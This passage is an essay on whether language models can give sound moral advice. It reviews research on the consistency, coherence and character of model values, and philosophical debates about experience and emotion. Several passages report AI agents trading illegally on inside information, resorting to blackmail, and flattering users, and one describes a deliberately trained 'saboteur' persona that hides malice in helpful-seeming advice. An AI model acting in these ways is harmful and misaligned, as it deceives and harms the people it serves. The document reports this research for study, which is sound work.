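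So Nora can't assume that a professional ethicist would be unaffected by how she tells her story. If sensitivity to order and wording disqualified an adviser, it would disqualify everyone she could ask. But people did much better than the models on the yes-or-no test, which is the closest comparison available. Lee and colleagues had no human participants, so we don't know whether 18 per cent is worse than a thoughtful person would manage on the same 218 dilemmas.

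Inconsistent advice also does less damage when the adviser can recall what they said before, and a chatbot usually has no record of earlier conversations. If Nora's sister said "tell her" on Monday and "leave it" on Tuesday, she would probably remember, and Nora could ask what had changed her mind. A chatbot may give the opposite advice in a new conversation with no sign that anything has changed.

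### From inconsistent to unreliable

Krügel and colleagues argue that a reliable adviser must give the same advice on the same issue, and that ChatGPT was unreliable because it did not. The argument works well if each question has one right answer, because at least one of two opposite answers must then be wrong.

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of the same dilemma lets researchers put a minimum on its errors without knowing any of the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured opposite outcomes in 18 per cent of the pairs. If the same outcome was right in both versions of each dilemma, at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong, so at least 9 per cent of all its answers were wrong. For GPT-4o mini the minimum is about 24 per cent. People who disagree about the right answers, for example on euthanasia, could still accept these figures, which is rare for a measure of moral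 error.

The argument is weaker for a finely balanced question. Perhaps Nora could reasonably tell Jess this week, or give Mark until Friday to do it himself. A model that sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other would be inconsistent without ever giving bad advice. But its account of how close the decision is should stay the same. If it called speaking at once the obvious choice in one reply and waiting the obvious choice in another, at least one reply would be wrong to call the choice obvious, even if both options were acceptable.

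A model with no preference between two balanced outcomes might pick either, but it should answer "yes" to both questions about as often as "no" to both. GLM-4.6 answered "no" to both 55 times and "yes" to both five times. Indecision alone wouldn't produce such lopsided framing results, so something about the word "no" or about doing nothing must have influenced the answers.

The bias might still be useful. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people's biases often serve them well, and suggests judging a bias by how well it performs. A cautious adviser might well tell Nora to wait, since it has heard only her side and she can't take the news back once she has told Jess. For the same reasons, it would tell her to cancel the message before eight. A model that answered "no" to both questions would be recommending caution in the first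 case and the irreversible step in the second.

Nora can check for this by asking the question again in a new conversation with the wording reversed, so that "Should I tell her?" becomes "Should I keep this to myself?" If the recommended action changes, she knows not to rely on the advice, though she can still use any good reasons it contained.

Advice that stays the same can still be wrong. Nora's brother would tell her to keep out of it however she put the question, and a program that printed "say nothing" in reply to every message would be just as consistent. If Jess ought to know, both are always wrong. A model can also keep the same answer when it should change it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that models, including Centaur, diverge from people when a slight change of wording makes a large change in meaning. Nora could test for that by changing one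 word of her message so that, in the new version, Jess had once said she would never want to know.

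## Whether models have stable values

If the chatbot changes its advice once Jess has said she would never want to know, it has responded to one fact in one case. When people say that a friend values honesty, they mean more than this. The friend's judgements about different cases are consistent, so if she thinks Nora should tell Jess about Mark, she also thinks a seller should tell a buyer about a car's crash damage. Her judgements also change appropriately with the stakes, so she is keener for Nora to speak if the lease is for five years than for a month. She also acts on her values, which for an adviser includes telling Nora things she would rather not hear.

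An adviser with stable values is easier to trust, because Nora can roughly predict its advice on her next problem. Bad values are also easier to discover and allow for if they are stable.

### Reading values off forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. "Prefer" here need only mean that a model picks one option more often than the other.

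They then tried to summarise each model's choices in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the model prefers. Models don't always answer the same way, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each utility as varying randomly around an average. The chance that a model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ[(average of x − average of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y)]

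Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Jess learns the truth before she signs" has an average utility of 1.0, "Jess and Mark enjoy a happy month" has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference of 0.6 divided by √0.36 is 1, so the model would choose the first outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

Numbers like these can describe a model's choices well only if the choices rarely form cycles, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The larger the model, the better its utility function predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest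 utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

Some of these values were disturbing. By comparing the utilities of different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived this figure from curves fitted to many smaller choices, and the model never made that trade itself. Still, the result suggests a model's choices can reveal a ranking that nobody intended.

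### Rankings that appear only in the average

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of one-sentence wrongs, each violating a different principle, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, and asked which was worse. They tested all 21 pairs of seven principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 answers for each model, or 60 sets in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model and checked whether each set could have come from a ranking of the seven wrongs.

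| What the answers had to fit | Sets that did, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 |

The first result shows that the models' answers had some structure, since deciding all 21 comparisons by coin flip would produce a complete ranking only about once in 400 sets. But much of that structure depended on which wrong was presented first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it sixth when the order was reversed.

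When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can mislead. Suppose a chatbot judges a broken promise worse than an insult 90 per cent of the time when the promise comes first, but only 30 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 60 per cent, which looks like a mild preference, although the chatbot's usual answer depends on the order.

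Some of the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore come from averaging. Averaging cancels a bias towards the first option and can uncover a weak preference underneath. But Nora describes her options in only one order, so the bias affects the reply she gets. Wasson and colleagues also had to turn off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, and they don't know whether reasoning would have produced steadier rankings.

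The kind of option being compared seems to matter too. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports cyclic preferences in nearly all the models tested when they chose between broad values, including one cycle among self-direction, conformity and stimulation. Models may rank particular events more consistently than abstract values, as people often do.

### Climbing a ladder

A utility function that fits one set of choices may fail on the next. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They proceeded in four steps:

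1. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each, changing a single property. Each statement became the middle rung of a seven-rung ladder.
2. People revised the faulty ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that the rungs were in a clear order. One hundred ladders passed.
3. They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each, half of them with the options reversed.
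4. For each ladder and fixed statement, they checked whether the model ever chose a higher rung less often than the one below it.

Suppose the ladder is about a friend who learns the truth in time to avoid a bad lease, and the fixed alternative is that a neighbour gets back a stolen bicycle. With invented figures, three models might choose the friend this often:

| Length of the lease she avoids | Model A | Model B | Model C |
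|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Three months | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| Six months | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| One year | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Two years | 70% | 45% | 100% |
| Three years | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| Five years | 95% | 95% | 100% |

Model A passes, but Model B fails because its win rate drops from 50 to 45 per cent, although that is a difference of one answer in 20. Model C also passes, because its win rate never falls. It may give any bad lease more weight than a bicycle, or it may ignore the length of the lease.

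A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 ladder-and-statement comparisons that pass. A comparison fails if, at some point, making an outcome better made the model less likely to choose it. A score of 70 per cent therefore means that 30 per cent of the comparisons failed in this way, not that the model made the right choice 70 per cent of the time. The version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text scored lowest, at about 10 per cent. Seven of the other 15 configurations, all of them post-trained, scored between 70 and 80 per cent. The average was 59.5 per cent.

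The comparison between 10 and 80 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of post-training. Ajayi and colleagues calculated the text predictor's win rates from its exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny drop counted as a failure. The other models mostly gave the same answer every time, which makes ties likely, and ties counted as passes. On a measure that allows small drops, the text predictor was among the best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1 per cent with reasoning, but its win rates were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend. Like Model C, it may have passed partly because it did not respond to the rungs.

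More worryingly, when the models compared two rungs directly, they chose the better one between 91 and 99 per cent of the time. A model could therefore prefer avoiding a two-year lease to avoiding a one-year lease, and prefer avoiding a one-year lease to the bicycle, but still prefer the bicycle to avoiding a two-year lease.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Models also did worse on religion and personal freedom than on the protection of life and species. That might reflect real disagreement in the text they learned from, but these subjects had only one to four ladders each. Almost a third of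 the ladders were about American politics, so the study is weaker evidence about advice to friends.

### Three dilemmas for agents

For *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans gave nine leading models three simulated jobs as agents, meaning that the models acted for someone by using software tools. In the first, a chemical leak is developing, but the agent has been told to wait for legal review. In the second, the agent is supposed to recommend upgrades, but a confused elderly customer has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a customer asks a financial service how it uses her data, and the agent has been told to send her a link instead of explaining.

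Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each story in different words and raised the stakes in five steps, for example by increasing the price of the upgrade. They ran every combination 100 times. They didn't decide which action was right, except in extra versions where everyone involved wanted the same thing and the people in charge allowed it. From the results they calculated four scores:

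| Property | What it requires | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording alone doesn't change the decision | 1 minus the spread between rewordings, as a share of the largest possible spread |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, decisions stay the same or move in one direction | Net change ÷ total change |
| Decisiveness | Repeated runs end in the same decision | 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in which the agent acts |
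| Pareto viability | The agent takes the option that everyone prefers and the people in charge allow | 2c − 1, where c is the share of runs in which it does so |

Suppose an agent acts in 20, 40, 30, 60 and 80 per cent of runs as the stakes rise. The net change is 60 percentage points and the total movement is 80, so its monotonicity is 60/80, or 0.75, before correcting for chance. An agent that acts in 90 per cent of runs has a decisiveness of 0.64, and one that acts in 50 per cent has a decisiveness of 0.

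The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, which is the fourth root of their product. With scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.68 and the ordinary average is 0.75. If the last score were 0, the ordinary average would fall only to 0.68, while the geometric mean would fall to 0. Libert and colleagues chose the geometric mean because they think an agent needs all four properties, so strength in three shouldn't make up for the absence of the fourth. For example, decisiveness wouldn't improve an agent that reliably did the opposite of what everyone wanted.

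Average scores over the three jobs ranged from 0.53 (GPT-5.4) to 0.75 (Kimi K2.6). A good score in one job didn't predict a good score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the question about data. Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by up to 99 percentage points, and it changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one case for eight of the nine models.

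The agents did best at responding to the stakes. Monotonicity was below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2 per cent when it would take half the customer's pension. An agent that cared about the customer would behave this way, at least on this one question.

Firm values can also make an agent rigid. In the data job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always explained the policy, so it was very decisive. But it sometimes still explained it even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked for the link. Aristotle would hardly call this practical wisdom, because the agent followed its usual rule when the situation called for something else.

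For some models, a setting that the user never sees can also largely determine whether an agent behaves honestly. This setting, called temperature, controls how often the software picks less probable words. Libert and colleagues kept it at 0.7 in their main study but varied it in an older test in which an agent can trade illegally on inside information. They ran this test on seven models, most of them older than those in the main study. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3 per cent at 0.6. Three models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, never did so at any temperature.

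### What models say and what they do

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with two questionnaires designed for people. One asks which values matter in moral judgements, and the other asks how wrong particular acts are. Each model was reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but the values it endorsed in the first conflicted with its judgements in the second. The paper calls this hypocrisy, but that word usually means failing to do what one says, and both questionnaires test only what a model says.

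Later work compares models' stated values with their choices and judgements. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, although its choices imply that it does. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models' descriptions of their own values failed to predict their later judgements.

Experiments on agents also show that a model's conduct can depend on details absent from its stated values. In the insider trading test, the share of runs in which Llama 3.3 broke the law ranged from 0 to 88.7 per cent, depending on details such as the company's name. Libert and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which agents could resort to blackmail. Calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected its behaviour more than removing the conflict that gave it a motive. These results are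 hard to reconcile with models' descriptions of themselves, few of which would make honesty depend on a company's name.

They still don't measure the gap directly, because Libert and colleagues did not first ask the agents what they valued. A direct test would ask a model what an agent should do about the elderly customer and then, in a separate run, give it the agent's job. Nora's chatbot would need a similar test of how it advises, since that is the conduct that matters to her. Researchers could ask the model whether a good adviser should point out that a user's dislike of someone may be distorting her judgement, then send it messages like Nora's and count how often it points this out.

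### One character among many

The way models learn may explain both the consistency and the inconsistency in these results. A model trained to predict text has to continue text written by nurses, con artists, judges and teenagers, so it learns to imitate many characters. According to a line of research that Ajayi and colleagues describe, the model takes on one of these characters in conversation. Post-training then makes one of them, a helpful assistant, much more likely to appear than the rest. If this is right, the values that Nora encounters belong to the assistant character, and they are stable only as long as the model keeps producing that character. The research suggests that the character corresponds to stable patterns inside the model that affect many kinds of behaviour.

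Developers deliberately try to shape their models' character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading companies want assistants with traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, partly to help them handle new and difficult situations and users with differing values. Anthropic uses a constitution, a written set of principles that a model applies to criticise its own replies during training. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a document describing the behaviour it wants.

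The companies don't publish the full details, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version and tried it on three small models. They wrote a constitution for each of 11 characters, made up of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". Anthropic's 2023 constitution instead told a model how to choose between two replies. A larger model answered as each character, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

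To test whether the trained characters would persist, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, then trained a separate program to guess which character had written each reply. On average, the trained characters persisted better than characters created by instructions in the prompt, which often gave way to a generic assistant. In another test, a version of the model without character training wrote the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. The program's guesses then scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that hadn't been trained on their own writing.

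This is good evidence that training can produce a lasting manner, but weaker evidence that it can produce lasting values, because a program could recognise the sarcastic character by its jokes. Maiya and colleagues say that the training changes manner more than content. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions all declined, each in its own style. The character that tells hard truths and the one that validates people's feelings might well advise Nora differently. Researchers would have to give both characters dilemmas like hers to find out whether their verdicts differ and whether each keeps its verdict when a user pushes back.

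Stable values are not necessarily good either. Maiya and colleagues used the same method to create the loving character and another of the 11, a saboteur that hides malice in advice that sounds helpful.

If post-training mainly strengthens the assistant's character in situations like those it covers, that character may weaken in unfamiliar ones. Some of the agents' results fit this hypothesis. Three models refused to trade illegally in all 27,000 reworded runs of the well-known insider trading test, while newer models from some of the same companies were inconsistent in the three new jobs. Libert and colleagues point out that the models that refused may have learned to recognise the published test. But insider trading is also plainly wrong, whereas the new jobs allow two defensible choices, and even a person of firm character might waver between them. A fairer test would use new cases with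 an obviously wrong option and make them less and less like anything in training.

### Values or only patterns

A more sceptical reading is that models have no values to weaken, only patterns learned from text. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, warns that a model may do well on moral tests without having stable moral beliefs. Some models change their moral arguments to suit the political identity that a prompt suggests. Ajayi and colleagues think "inherited distributional regularity" describes their results better than coherent values do, meaning that the models reproduce patterns in their training text, including its contradictions.

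Libert and colleagues think their results could mean either that a model has an underlying policy that it applies with errors, or that it has no such policy. If there is a policy, training could teach the model to apply it more reliably. If there isn't, Libert and colleagues think that further training of the model's replies won't be enough, and that developers would have to restrict where and how people use the model.

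The two readings make different predictions:

| Test | If a model has values but applies them unreliably | If it has only patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a case in many new styles | Decisions scatter around the same point | The point itself moves with the style |
| Present unfamiliar cases | Earlier choices predict the new ones | They predict only cases that resemble the training text |
| Alter the part of the model that seems to represent a value | Judgements and actions change together in many kinds of case | Only cases like those used to find it change |
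| Train for robustness on some cases | Other cases improve too | Only those cases improve |

There is some evidence on the second and third tests. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, the position of a rung helped to predict choices they had held back, which is more than one would expect from noise. But the held-back choices came from the same ladders, so they were fairly familiar. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar success with moral categories such as fairness, but adds that these internal representations can be brittle and biased. Finding a value inside a model doesn't show that the value affects its decisions. To test that, researchers would have to change the internal activity and see whether the model's advice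 to Nora and its treatment of the elderly customer changed together.

People's values come from upbringing and imitation, and their judgements also vary with the wording of a question, so imitation or sensitivity to wording alone doesn't show that a model has no values. If a model passed all four tests, Nora could rely on its values much as she relies on a friend's, whatever philosophers called them. Some people would still object that a program can't value honesty if nothing matters to it. The tests couldn't settle that, because they measure only what a model does and what causes its behaviour.

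## Whether an adviser needs to have lived and felt

People who object that nothing matters to a chatbot often add that nobody has ever cheated on it. They could mean that it doesn't know what betrayal is like, that it can't feel what is wrong with betrayal, or that it has never had to live with having given a friend bad advice. These objections are easy to confuse, but a person can accept one and reject the others, and each would rule out relying on a chatbot for different kinds of advice.

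### Knowing what betrayal is like

The complaint about what betrayal is like can be set out as an argument:

1. To advise well on some moral problems, an adviser must know how good or bad certain experiences are for the people who have them.
2. Nobody can know this without knowing what the experiences are like.
3. Nobody can know what they are like without having had them, or something very similar.
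4. A language model has never had such experiences.
5. So a language model can't advise well on those problems.

The philosopher L. A. Paul is the best-known defender of the claim that you can know some experiences only by having them. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your vampire friends recommend it but say you have to become one to understand its value. Paul calls an experience transformative if it permanently changes what you care about and you can't know what it is like until you have it. Her real-life examples include having a child, emigrating and joining the military. No description can convey the blue of the sky to someone who has never seen colour, and Paul thinks the same is true of being in love. Someone who has had an experience can also more accurately imagine other situations that involve it.

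Paul writes mainly about people choosing their own futures, but Nora's problem shows why Paul's claim might matter for moral advice. If Nora keeps quiet, Jess may find out about Mark after moving in, and then learn that Nora knew all along. Nora needs to know how much worse that would be for Jess than hearing it now. A woman who had been the last to find out might tell Nora that the affair itself hurt less than remembering all the dinners where everyone else had known.

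The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies to Paul. Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Arpaly blames people's poor imaginations, which leave out details. Few people have considered, for example, that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. Arpaly adds that people overrate their imaginations and so dismiss testimony that would correct them, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative.

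Paul replies to Harman that if caring for a sibling taught someone what parenthood is like, becoming a parent would not be transformative for that person. Randell's *Familiar transformative experiences* similarly notes that if people can imagine transformative experiences in advance, it is unclear how having them could transform what they know.

Most of these replies defend human advisers better than they defend a model. Nora's sister may never have had an unfaithful boyfriend, but somebody has surely let her down, and she can draw on that experience. If a model has never experienced anything, it has nothing to draw on. Paul says even metaphor and poetry work only on people who have had the right sorts of experiences.

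A better defence of the model is that an adviser can know how bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. A bereavement counsellor who has never lost a close relative can learn from her clients which months are usually the hardest and which well-meant remarks hurt. A language model has learned from far more first-hand accounts than any counsellor could hear, and those accounts contain many of the details that Arpaly thinks people fail to imagine. The remark about the dinners is useful to Nora even if the adviser who passes it on has never been betrayed.

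Such accounts may not apply to the person asking for advice. The encyclopedia gives an example based on the work of the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or hasn't decided, can't conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it miraculous. Similarly, even if most people who write about hearing of an affair from a friend say they were glad to know, Jess could belong to a group who feel differently, such as people who already suspect and would rather not have it confirmed. People who write about an affair may also be unlike those who never mention it again. Jess's own remark that she would always want to know is better evidence than an average, so a good adviser would give it more weight.

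### What experiments on advice show

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested how much one person can learn from another's experience. Undergraduates predicted how they would react to a five-minute speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the date itself, such as the profile of the person they were about to meet. The same was true when students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation. Both the students and independent judges had expected the factual information to be more useful. According to Time, people still preferred their own predictions to other people's advice after learning how inaccurate their own predictions were.

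This result supports both sides. Experience mattered, because somebody had to go on the date to produce the useful information. But the next student benefited from a report of the date, which someone who had never been on one could have delivered just as well. The study therefore supports the reply that a model can advise by passing on testimony, though not by offering only a general description.

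The samples were small, with 25 students in the speed-dating experiment and 88 in the other. The students presumably already knew what it was like to enjoy or dislike someone's company, so the study doesn't test Paul's claim about entirely new kinds of experience. It also measured enjoyment rather than moral judgment, and Nora could predict Jess's feelings perfectly without knowing what she owes Jess.

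The word-game experiments that Scientific American mentions tested whether people who do something well give better advice about it. In the first, as Emma Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, more than 1,000 people had 60 seconds to find as many words as possible in a four-by-four grid of letters. Across the series, described in *Tips From the Top*, 8,693 people played after reading advice from earlier players. The best players' advice was no more useful than other players' advice, but people thought it had helped them more. They had not been told how their advisers had scored. The best players had written more advice, however, and people apparently took the greater amount as a sign that the advice was better.

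These experiments count against the assumption that the person who has managed their own relationships best will give Nora the best advice. They are weaker evidence that an adviser needs no experience, because every adviser had played the game. To test that, researchers would have to add advice from people who had only read about the game, or from a language model. People might also make the same mistake of confusing quantity with quality when a chatbot writes long replies.

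### Emotion as a way of detecting value

Someone could accept that a model can learn about betrayal from testimony and still doubt that it can tell what is wrong with it. That doubt rests on a different argument:

1. People discover that acts are right or wrong through emotions such as indignation, guilt and sympathy.
2. Nobody can discover it in any other way.
3. A language model has no emotions.
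4. So a language model can't discover that an act is right or wrong.

Moral sentimentalists give emotions and desires a leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates several such views, including the view that moral judgements consist at least partly of feelings and the view that feelings ultimately justify moral beliefs. In its example, a handyman spends a whole day fitting a neighbour's skylight for free, and the neighbour's wife cooks lunch for her husband but offers the handyman none. Readers tend to feel some hostility towards the neighbour and to think he acted wrongly, and sentimentalists hold that the feeling explains the thought. Nora, too, may have felt sick when she saw the kiss, well before she thought about the lease.

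Psychopathy looks like a natural test of this argument, because psychiatrists associate it with a lack of empathy and guilt. In *The Mask of Sanity*, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared a patient to a colour-blind man, writing that "he can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands". Many people suspect that chatbots also repeat words without understanding them. If people with blunted emotions couldn't tell right from wrong, that would be good evidence that moral judgement needs emotion.

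For a while, psychopaths seemed unable to tell moral rules from conventions. Children as young as three can do this. They accept that talking without raising a hand is fine if the teacher allows it, but they think hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995, Robert Blair reported that psychopaths were worse at drawing this distinction. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris points out that Blair tested only ten psychopaths, all in a treatment facility, and that the result depended on six of them. The psychopaths also made the opposite mistake to the one Blair had predicted, treating broken conventions as moral wrongs. Sackris suggests that they may have wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up.

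Later attempts to replicate Blair's result failed. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, found only a weak relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Sackris also cites a 2020 review of 25 years of research, in which Larsen and colleagues concluded that diagnosed psychopaths seem as capable of moral judgement as other people. Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, concluded more cautiously that there was too little evidence to infer that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

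Some findings still suggest that emotion matters. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, overall psychopathy scores didn't predict worse performance in Aharoni and colleagues' study, but scores for emotional deficits did. Other experiments have found that psychopathic traits impair judgements about causing fear but barely affect judgements about causing physical harm. That could matter for advice to Nora, since the harm to Jess would be emotional.

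Blunted emotions may affect conduct more than judgement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a study in which 102 students considered dilemmas about causing harm for a greater good. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would cause the harm, but no more likely to call it acceptable. An adviser with blunted emotions might therefore know what Nora ought to do and still give her bad advice, which would be a failure of what Lazar calls practical competence.

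This research makes it hard to argue that people need normal emotions to judge well. It doesn't show that moral judgement needs no emotion at all, because psychopaths still have some. In a 1997 study by Blair and colleagues, psychopathic men reacted less than other men to pictures of crying faces, but just as much to threatening ones. Sackris argues that people with generally dulled feelings should also struggle to choose food or clothes. Psychopaths also grow up among people with ordinary emotions, who teach them what is wrong. If they can learn to judge well from other people's reactions, a model might be able to as well.

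### What a competent system without feelings would show

Suppose a language model passed every test of moral competence and researchers somehow established that it felt nothing. Some sentimentalists could easily accept this result. Shaun Nichols argues that people treat a rule as moral when it forbids something they already respond to with negative emotion, such as making others suffer. But he thinks they can later apply the rule without feeling anything. Adam Smith likewise thought people make most moral judgements by general rules drawn from their emotional responses to particular cases.

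Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes another version, in which feelings detect properties outside us, as the skin detects heat. This comparison suggests that a system without feelings could detect those properties too. A thermometer feels nothing and measures temperature better than a hand does, but nobody would have known to build one if people had never felt hot or cold. Similarly, a model trained on human writing would owe its competence to people who felt indignation and guilt.

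Such a model would therefore refute the claim that every adviser needs feelings of its own, but moral knowledge could still ultimately come from feelings. Philosophers who think a moral judgement is partly a feeling would say the model wasn't making moral judgements, though they could still let Nora consult it as she would a thermometer. Sentimentalists would find it harder to explain a system that reached recognisable moral conclusions without learning anything from creatures that feel.

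A model might still fail where people have not yet formed any rules. Someone who meets a new kind of wrong may feel that something is off long before they can explain why. A model without feelings would have to extend rules from older cases. The varied and unfamiliar cases that Haas and her co-authors propose would help show whether it does this well.

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu looked for one sign that language models are missing something. In April 2025 they gave four models, now superseded, three kinds of choice. Taboo choices set a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. Tragic choices set two sacred values against each other, such as safety against preventing pollution. Routine choices involved only ordinary values, such as better pay or a shorter commute. In earlier research, people found tragic choices the hardest. The models'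 average difficulty ratings were 4.69 for tragic choices, 4.93 for routine ones and 2.30 for taboo ones. The difference between tragic and routine choices was not statistically significant.

Hubbard and colleagues hold that models can't feel guilt or shame. That might explain why sacrificing something sacred seemed no harder for the models than choosing a job. But GPT-4o showed the human pattern in 13 of its 15 runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only one. If neither model has feelings, something else, such as a difference in training, must explain the gap.

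Language models may have internal states that affect their behaviour in some of the ways emotions affect people's. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded its internal activity as it processed stories in which characters felt particular emotions, and extracted a pattern for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in other contexts where the emotion was relevant. Strengthening or weakening them changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved, for example by resorting to blackmail or flattering the user. The researchers call these states functional emotions. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they say the states may work very differently from human emotions.

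This result doesn't yet support the sentimentalists. It shows that emotion-like states affect what a model does, sometimes for the worse, but not that they help it recognise right and wrong. Researchers could test this by weakening a pattern such as guilt or compassion and asking the model what matters in Nora's case. If the model began to overlook the effect on Jess but could still work out the cost of leaving the lease, the pattern would seem to help it notice what matters morally. Even then, the model might not feel anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that attributing competence to a system doesn't imply that it has subjective experience.

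### Learning from mistakes without paying for them

The complaint that a chatbot never has to live with its bad advice is about how people become wise:

1. People become good advisers partly by learning from their own moral mistakes.
2. They learn from these mistakes only because the mistakes cost them something, such as a friendship or a night's sleep.
3. Giving bad advice costs a language model nothing.
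4. So a language model can't become a good adviser in this way.

The first premise is plausible. The encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience cites Cashman and Cushman (2020), who suggest that moral failure can teach people lessons and improve how they act, although nobody would want to fail on purpose. Suppose Nora's sister was at a party when she told a friend about an affair, and other guests could hear. She still winces when she thinks of the friend's face, and she would tell Nora to choose a private moment.

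But Nora can learn this from her sister without humiliating anyone herself, and a model can learn it from the many people who have written about similar mistakes. Post-training also changes how a model replies without the model having to suffer. Learning from a mistake requires correction, and pain is only one way to make a correction last. Pain can also teach the wrong lesson. Someone who lost a friend by telling her the truth might always advise silence afterwards, even if she had been right to speak.

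The argument does identify a weakness in how models learn. The sister saw what happened after she spoke, whereas developers seldom learn how a chatbot's advice turned out. Better follow-up could reduce this problem, even if the model still had nothing to lose.

Sparrow and colleagues would point out that Nora's sister is also answerable for her advice. This affects how careful she is, but it has no bearing on whether she could have learned what to say without suffering.

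### Which advice each argument would exclude

Even if all these arguments were sound, Nora could still use a chatbot for some things:

| If this were true | A model could not reliably | It could still |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who have been betrayed know how bad it is | Judge for itself how much the news would hurt Jess | Report what betrayed people have said |
| Only beings with emotions can discover what is wrong | Reach moral verdicts of its own | Suggest considerations for Nora to respond to |
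| Only people who pay for their mistakes learn from them | Grow wiser from the results of its own advice | Pass on lessons that others learned |

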